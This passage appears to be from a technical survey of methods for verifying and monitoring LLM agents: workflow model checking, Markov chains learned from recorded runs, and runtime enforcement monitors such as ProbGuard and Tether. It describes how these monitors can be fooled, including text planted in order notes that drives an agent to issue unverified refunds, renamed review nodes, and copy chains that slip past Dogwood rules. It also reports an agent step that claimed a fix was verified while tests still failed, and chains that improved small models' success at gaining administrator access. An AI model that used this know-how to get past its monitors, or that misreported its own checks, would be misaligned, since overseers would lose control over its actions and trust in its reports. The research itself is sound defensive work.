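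The paper proves that each check is correct about paths in the graph, but not every result carries over to the running agent. The optional human-review check covers every path, so its result carries over if the graph contains every real transition. The first two checks test only whether a path exists, and a run may be unable to follow an edge in the graph, as with the refund agent's arrow from *lookup* to *close*. For example, if a router lists the exit as a possible destination but its code never selects it, the graph passes even though the real workflow never ends. For these two checks, only a failure carries over, because a run cannot reach an exit if the graph has no path to one.

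### Checking that someone reviews a drafted email

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of events. A tool node produces an event named after the tool, and any other node produces an event named after the node's kind. The rule language has seven forms, such as a ban on an event or a requirement that one event follow another within k steps. Agentproof compiles each rule into a finite automaton.

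One of the rules in the paper is *draft_email → F human_review*, where F means "at some point in the future". In standard temporal logic, this is a liveness property, because after any finite trace the review could still come. Xavier and colleagues turn it into a safety property by requiring the review to come before the next draft. The automaton has three states:

| State | After a draft | After a review | After any other event |
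|---|---|---|---|
| idle | waiting | idle | idle |
| waiting | violated | idle | waiting |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

We can run the check on an invented workflow with six nodes. The entry leads to *draft*, which leads to a router. The router leads either to *review* or straight to *send*. *Review* also leads to *send*, which leads to the exit. In this workflow, *draft* and *review* call the two tools named in the rule.

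As before, the search covers pairs of a node and an automaton state, of which there are at most 6 × 3 = 18 here. It starts at (entry, idle) and moves to (draft, waiting) and then (router, waiting). It treats both edges out of the router as possible, so it continues to (review, idle) and (send, waiting). From there it reaches (send, idle), (exit, idle) and (exit, waiting). None of these eight pairs contains *violated*, so the workflow passes.

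Yet the workflow can go straight from the router to *send* and send an unreviewed email. The automaton is still in *waiting* when this run ends, and only a second draft would move it to *violated*. If we add an edge from *send* back to *draft*, the search finds the path draft, router, send, draft and reports a violation. The automaton's rule is weaker than the English sentence "a drafted email must be reviewed". A developer could catch the problem with the optional human-review check by listing *send* as a sensitive tool and marking *review* as a human node.

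The paper's rule for approving deployments, *deploy → F approve*, has a similar flaw. It requires an approval after each deployment, so the first deployment can go ahead before any approval. The rule language has no operators for the past and allows negation only in outright bans, so it cannot directly require an approval before a deployment or a verification before a refund.

### Results on 18 workflows

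Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, for tasks such as customer support, hiring and incident response. The workflows have 5 to 12 nodes, and some contain deliberate mistakes. The results therefore show what the tool can detect but not how common these defects are in real agents.

The tool found all the structural defects the researchers had put into five workflows. Two had dead ends. In a third, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever and could not reach the exit. A fourth had a router with unconditional edges, and a fifth had a tool node that declared no tools.

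Ten workflows had no human node, but whether that is a defect depends on the task. The paper reports 75% precision for this check, with one false positive, which implies only three clear violations. The other six must be cases the paper calls "arguable", which its precision formula excludes.

The researchers also wrote 15 rules and compared the graph search with 180 random traces, ten from each workflow. For bans and for rules requiring one event to follow another, the search found every violation that appeared in the traces. It also found one that did not appear in them, a draft without a review. Under the paper's definition of the automaton, the path with this violation must contain two drafts with no review between them. All 15 rules fit the rule language, but the same team designed both, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the selection.

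On synthetic graphs, the structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds for 50 nodes, 4 milliseconds for 1,000 and about 105 milliseconds for 5,000. In the 18 workflows, each rule search visited at most 24 pairs. The graph avoids state explosion because it records only a position in the workflow and no variables, whose values could multiply the number of states. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to the claim that this method finds structural defects in under a second, because the evidence is one study of 18 workflows.

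### When the extracted graph is wrong

A proof about the graph applies to the workflow only if the extractor has translated the workflow correctly. Xavier and colleagues call an extractor correct if the graph has exactly the steps and transitions that the framework permits. For a rule about every run, soundness requires only that the graph omits no steps or transitions and that its labels are correct.

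The researchers tested the extractors on 27 cases, and the extractors found every node and edge in the hand-labelled graphs. The test cases used stubs, simple stand-ins for the frameworks' objects, instead of real projects. Because the stubs were based on known patterns, this result is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a random sample of 27 real workflows. Even that score would be compatible with errors in up to about 10% of real workflows, at 95% confidence.

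The labels are less reliable than the nodes and edges. In LangGraph, the extractor treats a node as human review if its name contains "human". It would therefore classify a node called *manager_approval* as a language model step, leading to a false report of a missing review. The opposite error is more serious because a workflow with no reviewer could pass. For example, a node called *humanize_reply*, in which a language model makes a message sound friendlier, would count as human review.

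This matters more because the tool is also meant to catch attackers who can edit a workflow's definition. Such an attacker could replace a review step with an automatic step and keep the name. The team has not tested the tool against these attacks. They plan to look instead for the markers LangGraph uses to pause a workflow for human input. Developers could also label the human nodes explicitly, which Xavier and colleagues consider the most reliable option.

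Classification also affects the temporal rules. Under the paper's definitions, a node classified as human produces only the event "human", but the email rule requires a tool named *human_review*. A real review step can therefore fail to satisfy the rule because the extractor correctly classified it as human.

Some frameworks also let a workflow change its own graph while it runs, for example by adding an agent. The earlier proof then no longer applies, and the checker has to check the new graph. Even a correct graph can leave out effects that a tool has inside its node.

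### Branches that no run can take

The graph search assumes that any conditional edge can be taken, whatever its condition. This keeps the check sound but can produce false alarms. Suppose one router in a workflow routes emails for external customers to review and lets internal emails skip it. A later router sends external emails through one tool and internal emails through another. The graph contains a path where an email skips review as internal and then goes out through the external tool. If both routers read the same stored variable and nothing changes it in between, no run can follow this path.

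If each router instead asks a language model whether the customer is external, the path is possible, because the language model may answer differently the second time. Treating the language model's choices as unconstrained is then correct, and the alarm is real. A tool has to read the routers' code to tell the two cases apart, and Agentproof's graph does not include that code.

The refund agent's workflow graph could have one language model node with edges to all four tools and back. The graph leaves out the verification flag, so a search for a refund without verification would return the same spurious counterexample as the one-cell model. Agentproof has no refinement step that could add the flag as a predicate.

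Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms come from impossible branches. They report perfect precision for the structural checks, but that figure does not cover the search for rule violations. The search does not yet include the conditions on edges, which they leave to future work.

The method also requires the developer to fix a finite graph in advance, but Dantas and colleagues point out that most deployed agents decide on their steps as they go. For an open loop like Codex, the extracted graph would be close to the coarsest model, in which any tool can follow any other. The type checks and permission tokens described earlier do not need a graph, because they apply to each program or operation.

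### The language model as an oracle

AgentVerify, which Dantas and colleagues describe in an April 2026 preprint, makes the same assumption. It treats the language model as a *non-deterministic oracle*, a component that may return any answer, inside a finite state machine that represents the rest of the agent. Developers write separate temporal rules for memory, tool calls, added skills and points where a human must step in, and then combine them. AgentVerify covers more kinds of behaviour than Agentproof, whose rules mostly concern the order of steps in a workflow.

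The evidence for AgentVerify is weak. Dantas and colleagues place it among 12 studies with a high risk of bias, a group that includes preprints with limited evaluations in a single domain. They also found no study that applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

A check that treats the language model as an oracle proves a property only if it follows every answer the oracle could give. Many systems instead record a run and compare it with a temporal rule, which tests only the answers the model gave in that run. An accuracy score on recorded runs measures how well a system detects violations that have already happened, so it is not evidence that the agent cannot commit others.

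### Assuming that the language model follows its instructions

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It also represents a workflow as a graph and checks it before the workflow runs, but it gives each language model step a *precondition*, which states what must be true before the step, and a *postcondition*, which states what should be true afterwards. A language model writes most of these conditions from the step's instructions. The tool then uses Lean to check that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs.

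This check can find real mistakes in a workflow. In one example, a step that writes an answer needs a list of passages and a summary, but the step before it produces a list of snippets in a different format. In another, each step's instructions refer to the earlier conversation, but the step starts without it. After Wang and colleagues repaired this workflow, GPT-5.2 solved 62% of software problems with it, up from 52%.

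The proofs depend on the paper's *LLMExec* assumption, which is that if a step's precondition holds, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. The check follows the transition in which the step succeeds and omits those in which it fails. A real language model can take the omitted transitions, so the abstract model is not an over-approximation.

A developer could describe the refund agent whose rule exists only in its prompt as a workflow of two steps. The first step has the postcondition "the customer's identity is verified", and the second step, which pays the refund, has the same condition as its precondition. The conditions match, so the workflow passes. But the harness would still execute a refund if the language model skipped the verification or wrongly reported that it had succeeded. The search finds such runs when the language model is unconstrained,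 whereas LLMExec assumes they cannot happen.

The words "can produce" are also too weak for a safety property, which requires every possible result to be acceptable. Even if LLMExec is true, it guarantees only that a good result is possible at each step.

The assumption is weaker still in the Lean code that Wang and colleagues print. There, the axiom is that for every step whose precondition holds, some later state satisfies the postcondition. It does not mention the language model's output. It also applies to a step whose postcondition is always false, so it implies that an impossible state exists. From this contradiction, Lean can prove any statement. The tool's ordinary checks do not need such a step. But if we limit the axiom to postconditions that some later state can satisfy, it becomes trivially true and gives no information about what the language model will do.

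In practice, steps often fail. Wang and colleagues tested three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it, using five language models on 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The workflows that passed solved 58% of the problems on average, compared with 43% for the others, so the check helps select better workflows but doesn't ensure that they succeed. In one run on a bug in Django, a web framework, the step meant to verify the fix treated it as verified while tests were still failing.

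Wrong annotations seem to be a smaller problem. The researchers reviewed 1,460 conditions by hand and found errors in 36. Correcting them did not change any workflow's result.

Lean4Agent also has a separate stage that searches recorded runs for steps whose postconditions did not hold. It checks them with Lean or other programs where it can, and uses a language model as judge for the rest. This stage can locate a failure like the one in the Django run, but only after it has happened, and it does not cover unrecorded runs.

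## The second view: learn the model from recorded runs

A search that leaves the language model unconstrained shows that the refund agent whose rule exists only in its prompt can issue an unverified refund, but not how likely it is to do so. A shop deciding whether to deploy the agent also wants to know the likelihood. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, argues that the important question about an agent is how likely it is to fail within a given time or budget, rather than whether it can fail.

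Recorded runs can provide such numbers. A developer maps each concrete state in the logs to an abstract state, counts the moves between abstract states and converts the counts into probabilities. The resulting models can be small. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built models from twelve public collections of agent runs, and none had more than 43 states.

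A learned model may leave out behaviour that doesn't appear in the recorded runs, so it is usually not an over-approximation of the agent. A property that holds in the model may therefore fail for the agent. Checking the model gives estimates rather than proofs, and how useful they are depends on the number of runs and on what information the abstract states include.

### From counts to probabilities

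Suppose the shop records 1,000 conversations with the prompt-only refund agent. It uses four cells: *unverified*, *verified*, *closed* (for conversations that end without verification) and *violated*. The logs contain 2,500 steps that start in *unverified*:

| Next cell | Steps | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| unverified | 1,500 | 0.600 |
| verified | 790 | 0.316 |
| closed | 205 | 0.082 |
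| violated | 5 | 0.002 |

These probabilities form one row of a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Let x be the probability that a conversation in *unverified* eventually reaches *violated*. No violation can follow from *verified* or *closed*, so x = 0.6x + 0.002, which gives x = 0.005, or 0.5%.

A larger chain has one such equation for each state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) uses the standard matrix solution. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between states where the run continues, and let r hold the probabilities of moving from each of them straight to the outcome of interest. The probabilities of ever reaching that outcome are (I − Q)⁻¹r. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the expected numbers of visits to each state. A conversation with the refund agent spends 2.5 steps in *unverified* on average, so the probability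 of a violation is 2.5 × 0.002 = 0.005, as before. The probability of reaching the outcome within d steps is (I − Qᵈ)(I − Q)⁻¹r, which gives 0.32% for a violation within two steps.

In this example, the shop could have counted the five violations directly. A chain is more useful during a run, when the monitor must estimate the risk from the current state. It can also combine parts of different runs. If 10% of runs reach a risky state and 10% of visits to that state end badly, the chain estimates a 1% risk, even if few recorded runs contain the whole sequence. This estimate is valid only if what happens after the risky state does not depend on how the run got there.

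### Separating choices from outcomes

A Markov decision process (MDP) separates the agent's choices from their results. In each state the agent can choose among several actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. For example, a coding agent chooses to run the tests, and the tests then pass, fail or time out.

Koohestani's AgentGuard, an early system of this kind for language model agents, learns an MDP while the agent runs. The developer defines the states and actions by hand and adds a call that logs each transition. A background process updates the probabilities from the observed frequencies and passes the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. If a result crosses a limit the developer sets, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response. A later system, TriCEGAR, derives the states from execution logs.

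Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs using 14 tools. Storm computes Pmax, the highest probability of reaching a successful fix, and Emin, the lowest expected number of steps to completion. Both assume the most favourable choice in every state, but the paper treats them as forecasts of whether the agent will succeed and how long it will take. A high Pmax means only that some way of choosing would probably succeed, although a low Pmax does mean that success is unlikely whatever the agent chooses. Emin can stay low even while the agent repeats a loop it could leave.

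For the prompt-only refund agent, an MDP with *refund* as an available action in *unverified* gives a maximum violation probability of 1, the same as the unconstrained model, because the worst choice is to refund immediately. To get 0.5%, the shop has to include how often the agent makes each choice, which turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. That chain describes one language model with one prompt and one mix of customers, so the shop has to learn it again when any of these changes.

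AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani gives no figures for the accuracy of its predictions and acknowledges that runtime verification can't prove properties of paths nobody has observed.

### A monitor built from the safety property

In *Pro2Guard*, Wang and Sun (2025) use a learned Markov chain to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. They later revised the system and renamed it ProbGuard. Its predicates come from the safety property. For example, one rule says that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for longer than a time T while the stove is on. The predicates for this rule are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "at least T has elapsed", which give at most eight cells.

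The developer also specifies which transitions between cells are possible. ProbGuard then estimates the probability of moving from cell i to cell j as

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of cells that can follow i. Impossible transitions get probability zero. Adding 1 to each count, known as *Laplace smoothing*, prevents the chain from treating a possible transition as impossible just because the sample doesn't contain it.

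In a small sample, the added counts can determine the answer. Suppose the shop records only 30 conversations. If the true violation rate is 0.5%, there is an 86% chance that none of them contains a violation. Suppose none does, and 24 customers pass verification while 6 conversations close without it. After smoothing, the counts for leaving *unverified* are 25, 7 and 1. The added 1 alone produces an estimated risk of 1/33, or about 3%, which is six times the true rate.

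At run time, ProbGuard maps the agent's current state to a cell and looks up P_safe, the probability that the run will stay safe from there on. It intervenes if P_safe is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In one example, the unsafe cell represents states where a fork is inside a running microwave. The risk of reaching it is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. If the user allows at most 5%, the monitor intervenes when the robot puts the fork in, two steps before the violation.

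The intervention may stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current cell, the predicted risk and a request to reconsider. The harness still executes whatever the language model decides next, so the protection from a warning depends on how well the language model responds to it.

### What the sampling guarantee requires

Wang and Sun prove that a chain learned from enough runs is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). Let p be the true probability that a run satisfies the property and p̂ the chain's estimate. The chain is (ε, δ)-PAC-correct if |p̂ − p| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training runs.

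The proof relies on theorems that Bazille and colleagues published in 2020, and has three steps:

1. With enough visits to a cell, every estimated transition out of it is within ε′ of the true probability, except with probability at most δ/|S|, where |S| is the number of cells.
2. Adding up these failure probabilities shows that the estimates for all cells are accurate at once with probability at least 1 − δ.
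3. Errors of at most ε′ in the transitions change the final probability by at most B × ε′, where B is a *conditioning number* that measures how much the chain amplifies small errors. Choosing ε′ = ε/B keeps the final error within ε.

Halving the error in a frequency takes about four times as many observations, so the required number of visits grows with B². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and Sun calculate that the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

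In the driving tests, a car stays in the same cell from one moment to the next with a probability above 99.9%. This makes B between 10⁷ and 10⁸, too large for the guarantee to be practical. For these tests, Wang and Sun use unsmoothed frequencies, which reduces the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs. This weaker guarantee covers only the property that the monitor checks and assumes that transitions missing from the sample have probability zero.

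The experiments used 30 runs per household task or driving scenario, so neither guarantee applies to them. Wang and Sun chose this number to test whether the monitor helps with a realistic amount of data.

Even a chain that met the requirement would give little information about rare failures. An ε of 0.1 allows an error of ten percentage points, so the true risk could be 10% when the chain's estimate is 0.5%. Reducing ε to 0.001 could require about 10,000 times as many visits.

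### Results in a simulated household

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model:

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
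| warn and re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

ProbGuard's strictest stopping rule prevented about 94% of the unsafe runs but also about 82% of the task completions. Stopping runs at random until only 2.60% were unsafe would leave about 3.8% of tasks completed, compared with 10.42% under ProbGuard. The rule therefore distinguishes dangerous runs from safe ones, though most of the runs it stopped would have been fine.

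Re-prompting reduced completion far less, by about a fifth, while cutting unsafe runs by about two thirds. One run in seven was still unsafe because the language model could go ahead despite the warning.

The monitor itself adds little delay. Computing a probability with the model checker took 430 milliseconds on average, but the chain does not change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities in advance. Looking one up took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and less than 50 milliseconds for one with 32 states.

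### Results in simulated driving

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system built from neural networks and hand-written control code. Apollo contains no language model, so these tests show how the monitoring method works but not how well it predicts a language model's behaviour.

Some traffic rules set a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light. For these rules, ProbGuard adds an automaton that starts a countdown when the light changes and enters a violation state if time runs out. The search then covers pairs of a chain state and an automaton state, as in ordinary model checking.

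In seven scenarios that ended in a violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. Wang and Sun also measured how often it gave a false alarm on safe runs:

| Threshold θ | False alarms on safe runs | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 38.66 s |

At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor raised an alarm on every run, so it detected every violation without distinguishing unsafe runs from safe ones. At 0.3, it gave no false alarms, but in one scenario its warnings came an average of 0.01 seconds before the violation. That is too late to help, because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute its answer.

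REDriver, an earlier monitor, measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver did at its strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. ProbGuard therefore gives its earliest warnings at thresholds that would make it unusable on the road.

### Why more data cannot repair a bad abstraction

The PAC guarantee assumes that a true Markov chain exists over the cells and compares the learned chain with it. Such a chain exists if all concrete states in a cell have the same probability of moving to any given cell. If they differ in ways that affect the future, the next cell can depend on the agent's history as well as its current cell, and the Markov assumption then fails.

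Suppose an attacker has planted text in some of the order notes that the prompt-only refund agent reads. The text appears in 1% of training runs and raises the chance of an unverified refund from 0.1% to 40%. If the cells don't record whether the text is present, the chain learns the average:

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.499%

This is the 0.5% from the earlier example. More data only makes the estimate more precise. With 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.36% to 0.64%, and with a million runs it is about 0.49% to 0.51%. Neither interval includes 40% or 0.1%, and every conversation has one of those two risks.

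A monitor that allows a 5% risk would never intervene here, although about 80% of the violations occur in runs with planted text. The average is also correct only while planted text stays as common as it was in the recorded runs. If the attacker plants it in every order note, the violation rate rises to 40%, about 80 times the chain's estimate.

Adding a predicate for planted text would separate the two cases, but the monitor would then have to recognise that text. ProbGuard's method would not produce this predicate, because the refund rule does not mention order notes. The new predicate would also divide the data, so only about 100 of 10,000 recorded runs would help estimate the risk when the text is present.

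Wang and Sun acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors caused by an inadequate abstraction. The unconstrained model of the first view doesn't have this weakness, because it allows whatever the planted text might cause the language model to do. But the shop cannot use it to find that one conversation is 400 times as risky as another.

### Testing the Markov assumption

Tran-Truong and Le recommend testing a chain before using it. Their tool, TraceToChain, groups recorded steps into states, fits a chain and applies two tests. The first compares the chain with a second-order version, in which the next state depends on the last two. This test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether successful runs take as many steps as the chain predicts. If the chain fails either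 test, they advise withholding conclusions about reliability.

They first tried this on synthetic data. All 30 collections of runs from a first-order chain passed both tests. All 15 collections from a second-order chain passed the run-length test but failed the AIC test. A first-order chain can therefore correctly predict when runs will succeed while being wrong about the steps that lead to success.

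In a further experiment, the tool learned a model from 200 synthetic runs for each of seven agent types and predicted the success rate at each step of another 200. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points. True Markov chains generated all the runs, so the result shows that the tool can recover a chain when the runs come from one. Tran-Truong and Le have not yet applied the procedure to raw traces from real agents.

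Real traces give some reason to doubt a chain that predicts an agent's next action from its last one alone. Cho and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about the next action remains once earlier actions are known. For SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 bits given the last action, 0.80 bits given the last two and 0.79 bits given the last three. The last action is the most informative, but adding the one before it removes about a quarter of the uncertainty that remains.

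Looking back one more step might not reveal the planted text either. If the text came early in the conversation and the agent then behaved normally until the refund, the last two cells would both be *unverified*, just as they would be without the text.

By repeating the same task, the shop can learn that its cells omit something important, but not what it is. Tran-Truong and Le prove that repeated runs sharing a hidden condition all succeed more often than independent runs with the same average success rate. The same reasoning applies to failures. If the shop runs each conversation twice with the same order notes, both runs end in a violation in about 16 of every 10,000 pairs, compared with an expected 0.25 for independent runs.

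### One state for each kind of action

Cho and colleagues define states by the last recorded action, much like the five-state refund model. Their method first turns each message or tool call into a symbol, such as the name of the tool. It then arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where runs share a branch until their symbols differ. Finally, it merges all points that follow the same symbol. With n different symbols, the resulting model has n + 1 states, including the start.

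At this stage, the automaton accepts every recorded sequence and others that combine parts of different runs. The method then deletes any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes noise, but it may also remove the event that a safety check is meant to find. If only one of 1,000 recorded conversations began with a refund, the automaton would no longer show that the agent can begin with one. It would then no longer over-approximate even the recorded runs.

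The automata have 7 to 43 states and take about a tenth of a second or less to build. On new runs from the same collections, they followed at least 99.7% of the steps on average. They also rejected at least 99.9% of sequences made by shuffling the steps of real runs, so they capture constraints on the order of actions. But each constraint concerns only two neighbouring actions. An automaton for the refund agent would allow *lookup* after *start* and *refund* after *lookup*, so it would accept an unverified refund as a normal run.

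Cho and colleagues argue that an agent's structure depends more on its harness and tasks than on its language model. A single automaton built from the runs of four language models on τ²-Bench could follow all the runs of each. This is weak evidence, because the automaton contains the transitions of all four by construction. The more convincing evidence is that automata built separately for each language model share 80% to 92% of their transitions.

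The researchers also use the automaton to predict which runs will fail. They evaluate the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Predicting failure from how well a run fits the automaton gives an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Using the time spent in each state, error rates, message lengths and the improbability of each step raises the AUROC to between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the dataset.

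A simpler monitor flags SWE-agent runs that keep returning to the same states. On average, it flags a run 32% of the way through. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.904, but flagging every run would score 0.914 because 84.3% of the runs in this dataset fail. Of the runs the monitor flags, 85.9% fail, only slightly more than the overall rate.

Cho and colleagues also compared their predictor with ProbGuard on five datasets. Their predictor had an average AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.641 for ProbGuard. The datasets have no safety predicates, so Cho and colleagues gave ProbGuard one state per action instead. The comparison shows how much ProbGuard depends on well-chosen predicates, but not how well it predicts violations when it has them. It also covers failures such as a failed bug fix, which are different events from safety rule violations.

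### Learning the states from the runs

Two runs that have just performed the same action may be in different situations. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) try to infer such differences from what happens next. They recorded an agent trying to gain administrator access to 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs on each machine.

A language model first groups the agent's commands and the machine's replies into categories, merges categories with similar meanings, and labels each step with a pair such as "checked permissions, found something exploitable". An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges points where the same continuations occur with similar frequencies. Points with the same label can remain separate if different steps tend to follow them, so the states of the resulting Markov chain can encode relevant parts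 of the history.

This helps only if the hidden difference affects the labels. Two refund conversations with the same labels so far are at the same point in the tree, even if only one contains planted text. Alergia can't separate them, no matter how many runs it receives.

On one machine, the chain shows that after discovering it could run any command as administrator, the agent used this access immediately only 30% of the time. Otherwise it kept exploring, although it already had what it needed. Every path in the chain ends in success, but with only 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

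Weaker language models can also use the learned chains. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave two small models one suggested action at a time during the attack, taken from the learned chain. Ministral-14b's successes rose from 1 to 23 out of 60 runs, and ministral-8b's rose from 3 to 17. Giving the models the most common successful path in advance worked less well, and reduced the smaller model's successes from 3 to 1. A chain can provide useful suggestions if it contains some good strategies, but a safety check requires it to contain every dangerous one.

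One of the chains has 57 states and was learned from 20 runs of at most 20 steps each. That gives an average of at most about seven recorded steps per state, too few to estimate transition probabilities reliably. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues make this chain readable by reducing it to the seven states on the shortest paths to success. In another chain, they keep only the most probable transitions from each state and merge states that form loops. These simplified chains can show how the agent usually succeeds, but a check on them could miss an improbable violation. They leave formal verification of the learned models to future work.

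## The third view: force the agent to stay inside the model

A developer can write the model first and make the agent obey it, instead of looking for a model that fits the agent. The model then serves as a policy, and a monitor between the agent and its tools blocks every action the policy does not allow.

Suppose the policy is an automaton, and the monitor stores the automaton's current state q. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor looks for a transition from q labeled with that action. If there is one, the action runs and the monitor moves to the next state. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action and stays in q. Every sequence of executed actions is therefore a path through the policy, whichever language model proposes them. For the actions that pass through the monitor, the policy is an over-approximation of the agent's behavior by construction.

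When a monitor enforces the model, a missing transition blocks a legitimate action instead of producing a false guarantee. For example, deleting the arrow from *lookup* to *refund* made the five-state refund model unsound, because a verified customer who asks about a second order can still get a refund. If a monitor enforces the smaller model, the harness refuses that refund, so the proof is correct but the customer doesn't get the money.

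The verification flag in the original refund agent is already a monitor of this kind, with one state for each setting of the flag. For the agent whose rule exists only in its prompt, the remedy under this view is to put the flag back.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a violation. It describes such monitors as *security automata*. A security automaton has a countable set of states Q, some of them initial, a set I of input symbols, and a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which maps a state and an input symbol to the set of possible next states. The monitor tracks every state the automaton could be in and stops the program if a proposed step would leave no possible states.

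His first example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, which allows any step. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which has a transition for every step except sending a message, so an attempt to send one ends the run.

Schneider derives three conditions from what such a monitor can know:

- The policy must judge each run by itself, because the monitor sees only one run.
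- If a partial run violates the policy, every continuation must violate it too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- Every violation must show after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to act at some point.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. "The task is eventually completed" is a liveness property, so no unfinished run violates it, and stopping the agent would only ensure the task stays unfinished. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

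A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties by stopping the agent. A violation of "No customer waits more than ten minutes" is easy to identify, but the customer keeps waiting after the agent stops. If the shop limits tool calls instead of minutes, the monitor can enforce the limit by stopping the agent before the call that would exceed it, although the customer still isn't served.

Later researchers proved that monitors can enforce more properties if they can insert actions of their own. For example, the refund agent's harness could pay an approved refund itself when the conversation closes. Ordinary code would then complete that part of the task, so it would no longer depend on the language model.

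Information flow fails the first condition. Whether an email reveals an account number depends on what the agent would have written if the number had been different, and no single run shows that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which blocks leaks along with some harmless behaviour.

### Tether's security state

A coding agent would be nearly useless if it could not send anything after reading a file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor from Google DeepMind and its collaborators that uses a finer rule for agents with command-line access. In its example, an agent may read a company's server inventory but must not send it to GitHub. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report, then runs the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and block the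 second.

Tether's state is a triple ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is a security label for everything the language model has seen so far, P is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator, and σ maps each file or network address to a security label. The confidentiality order for labels is Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and a second scale separates trusted from untrusted data. The *join* of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label at least as restrictive as both.

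Eleven abstract actions change this state. The table gives simplified versions of five:

| Action | Effect on the state |
|---|---|
| read file r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| write to file r | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
| copy file a to b | σ(b) becomes σ(a) ⊔ the label of b's folder |
| upload file r to a host | none |
| change privilege to p | P becomes p |

When the agent writes to a file, the file's label rises to at least T, because the language model may be repeating something it read earlier. Copying a file does not change T, because the data never reaches the language model.

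A policy consists of rules that match an action and test the state. One rule allows an upload only if T ⊔ σ(r) is Public or the host is on an approved list. In the example, the copy changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive, so the second upload fails this test. It would also fail if the agent first passed the inventory through ten temporary files, because each copy keeps the label.

Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an Amazon monitor that keeps a log of past events but no labels. A Dogwood rule has to spell out the chain of copies that led to the uploaded file. If m actions can copy data, there are mʲ chains of length j, and an agent can evade any finite list of them by adding one more copy. A rule against uploading anything written after someone read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block unrelated files.

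### What Lean proves about the policy

The policy language is part of Lean, so the proofs are about the same definition that runs as the monitor. Some of the theorems hold for every policy. For example, if a policy requires a second policy, the first cannot permit an action that the second denies. The order of the rules does not matter, and a denied action leaves the state unchanged.

Sistla and colleagues also proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy they used in their experiments, including that Secret data never leaves the local machines and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. An agent can create any number of files, so the state has no fixed size and an exhaustive search is impossible. The proofs instead use induction on the length of the trace. A language model writes the proofs and Lean checks them, rejecting any that contain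 a mistake.

One invariant is that Secret data never reaches the language model. Suppose T starts at Sensitive or below. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise T, and the policy allows either one only if the data's label is at most Sensitive. The join of two such labels is also at most Sensitive, so T never reaches Secret. Lean also proves the harder part, that Secret data cannot lose its label on the way, for instance in a series of copies.

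### From shell commands to abstract actions

These theorems are about sequences of abstract actions, but the agent produces shell commands. A command that runs a Python script does not reveal which files the script will read. Tether therefore runs each command first and decides afterwards whether its effects may stand. A component called Isolate handles this in four steps:

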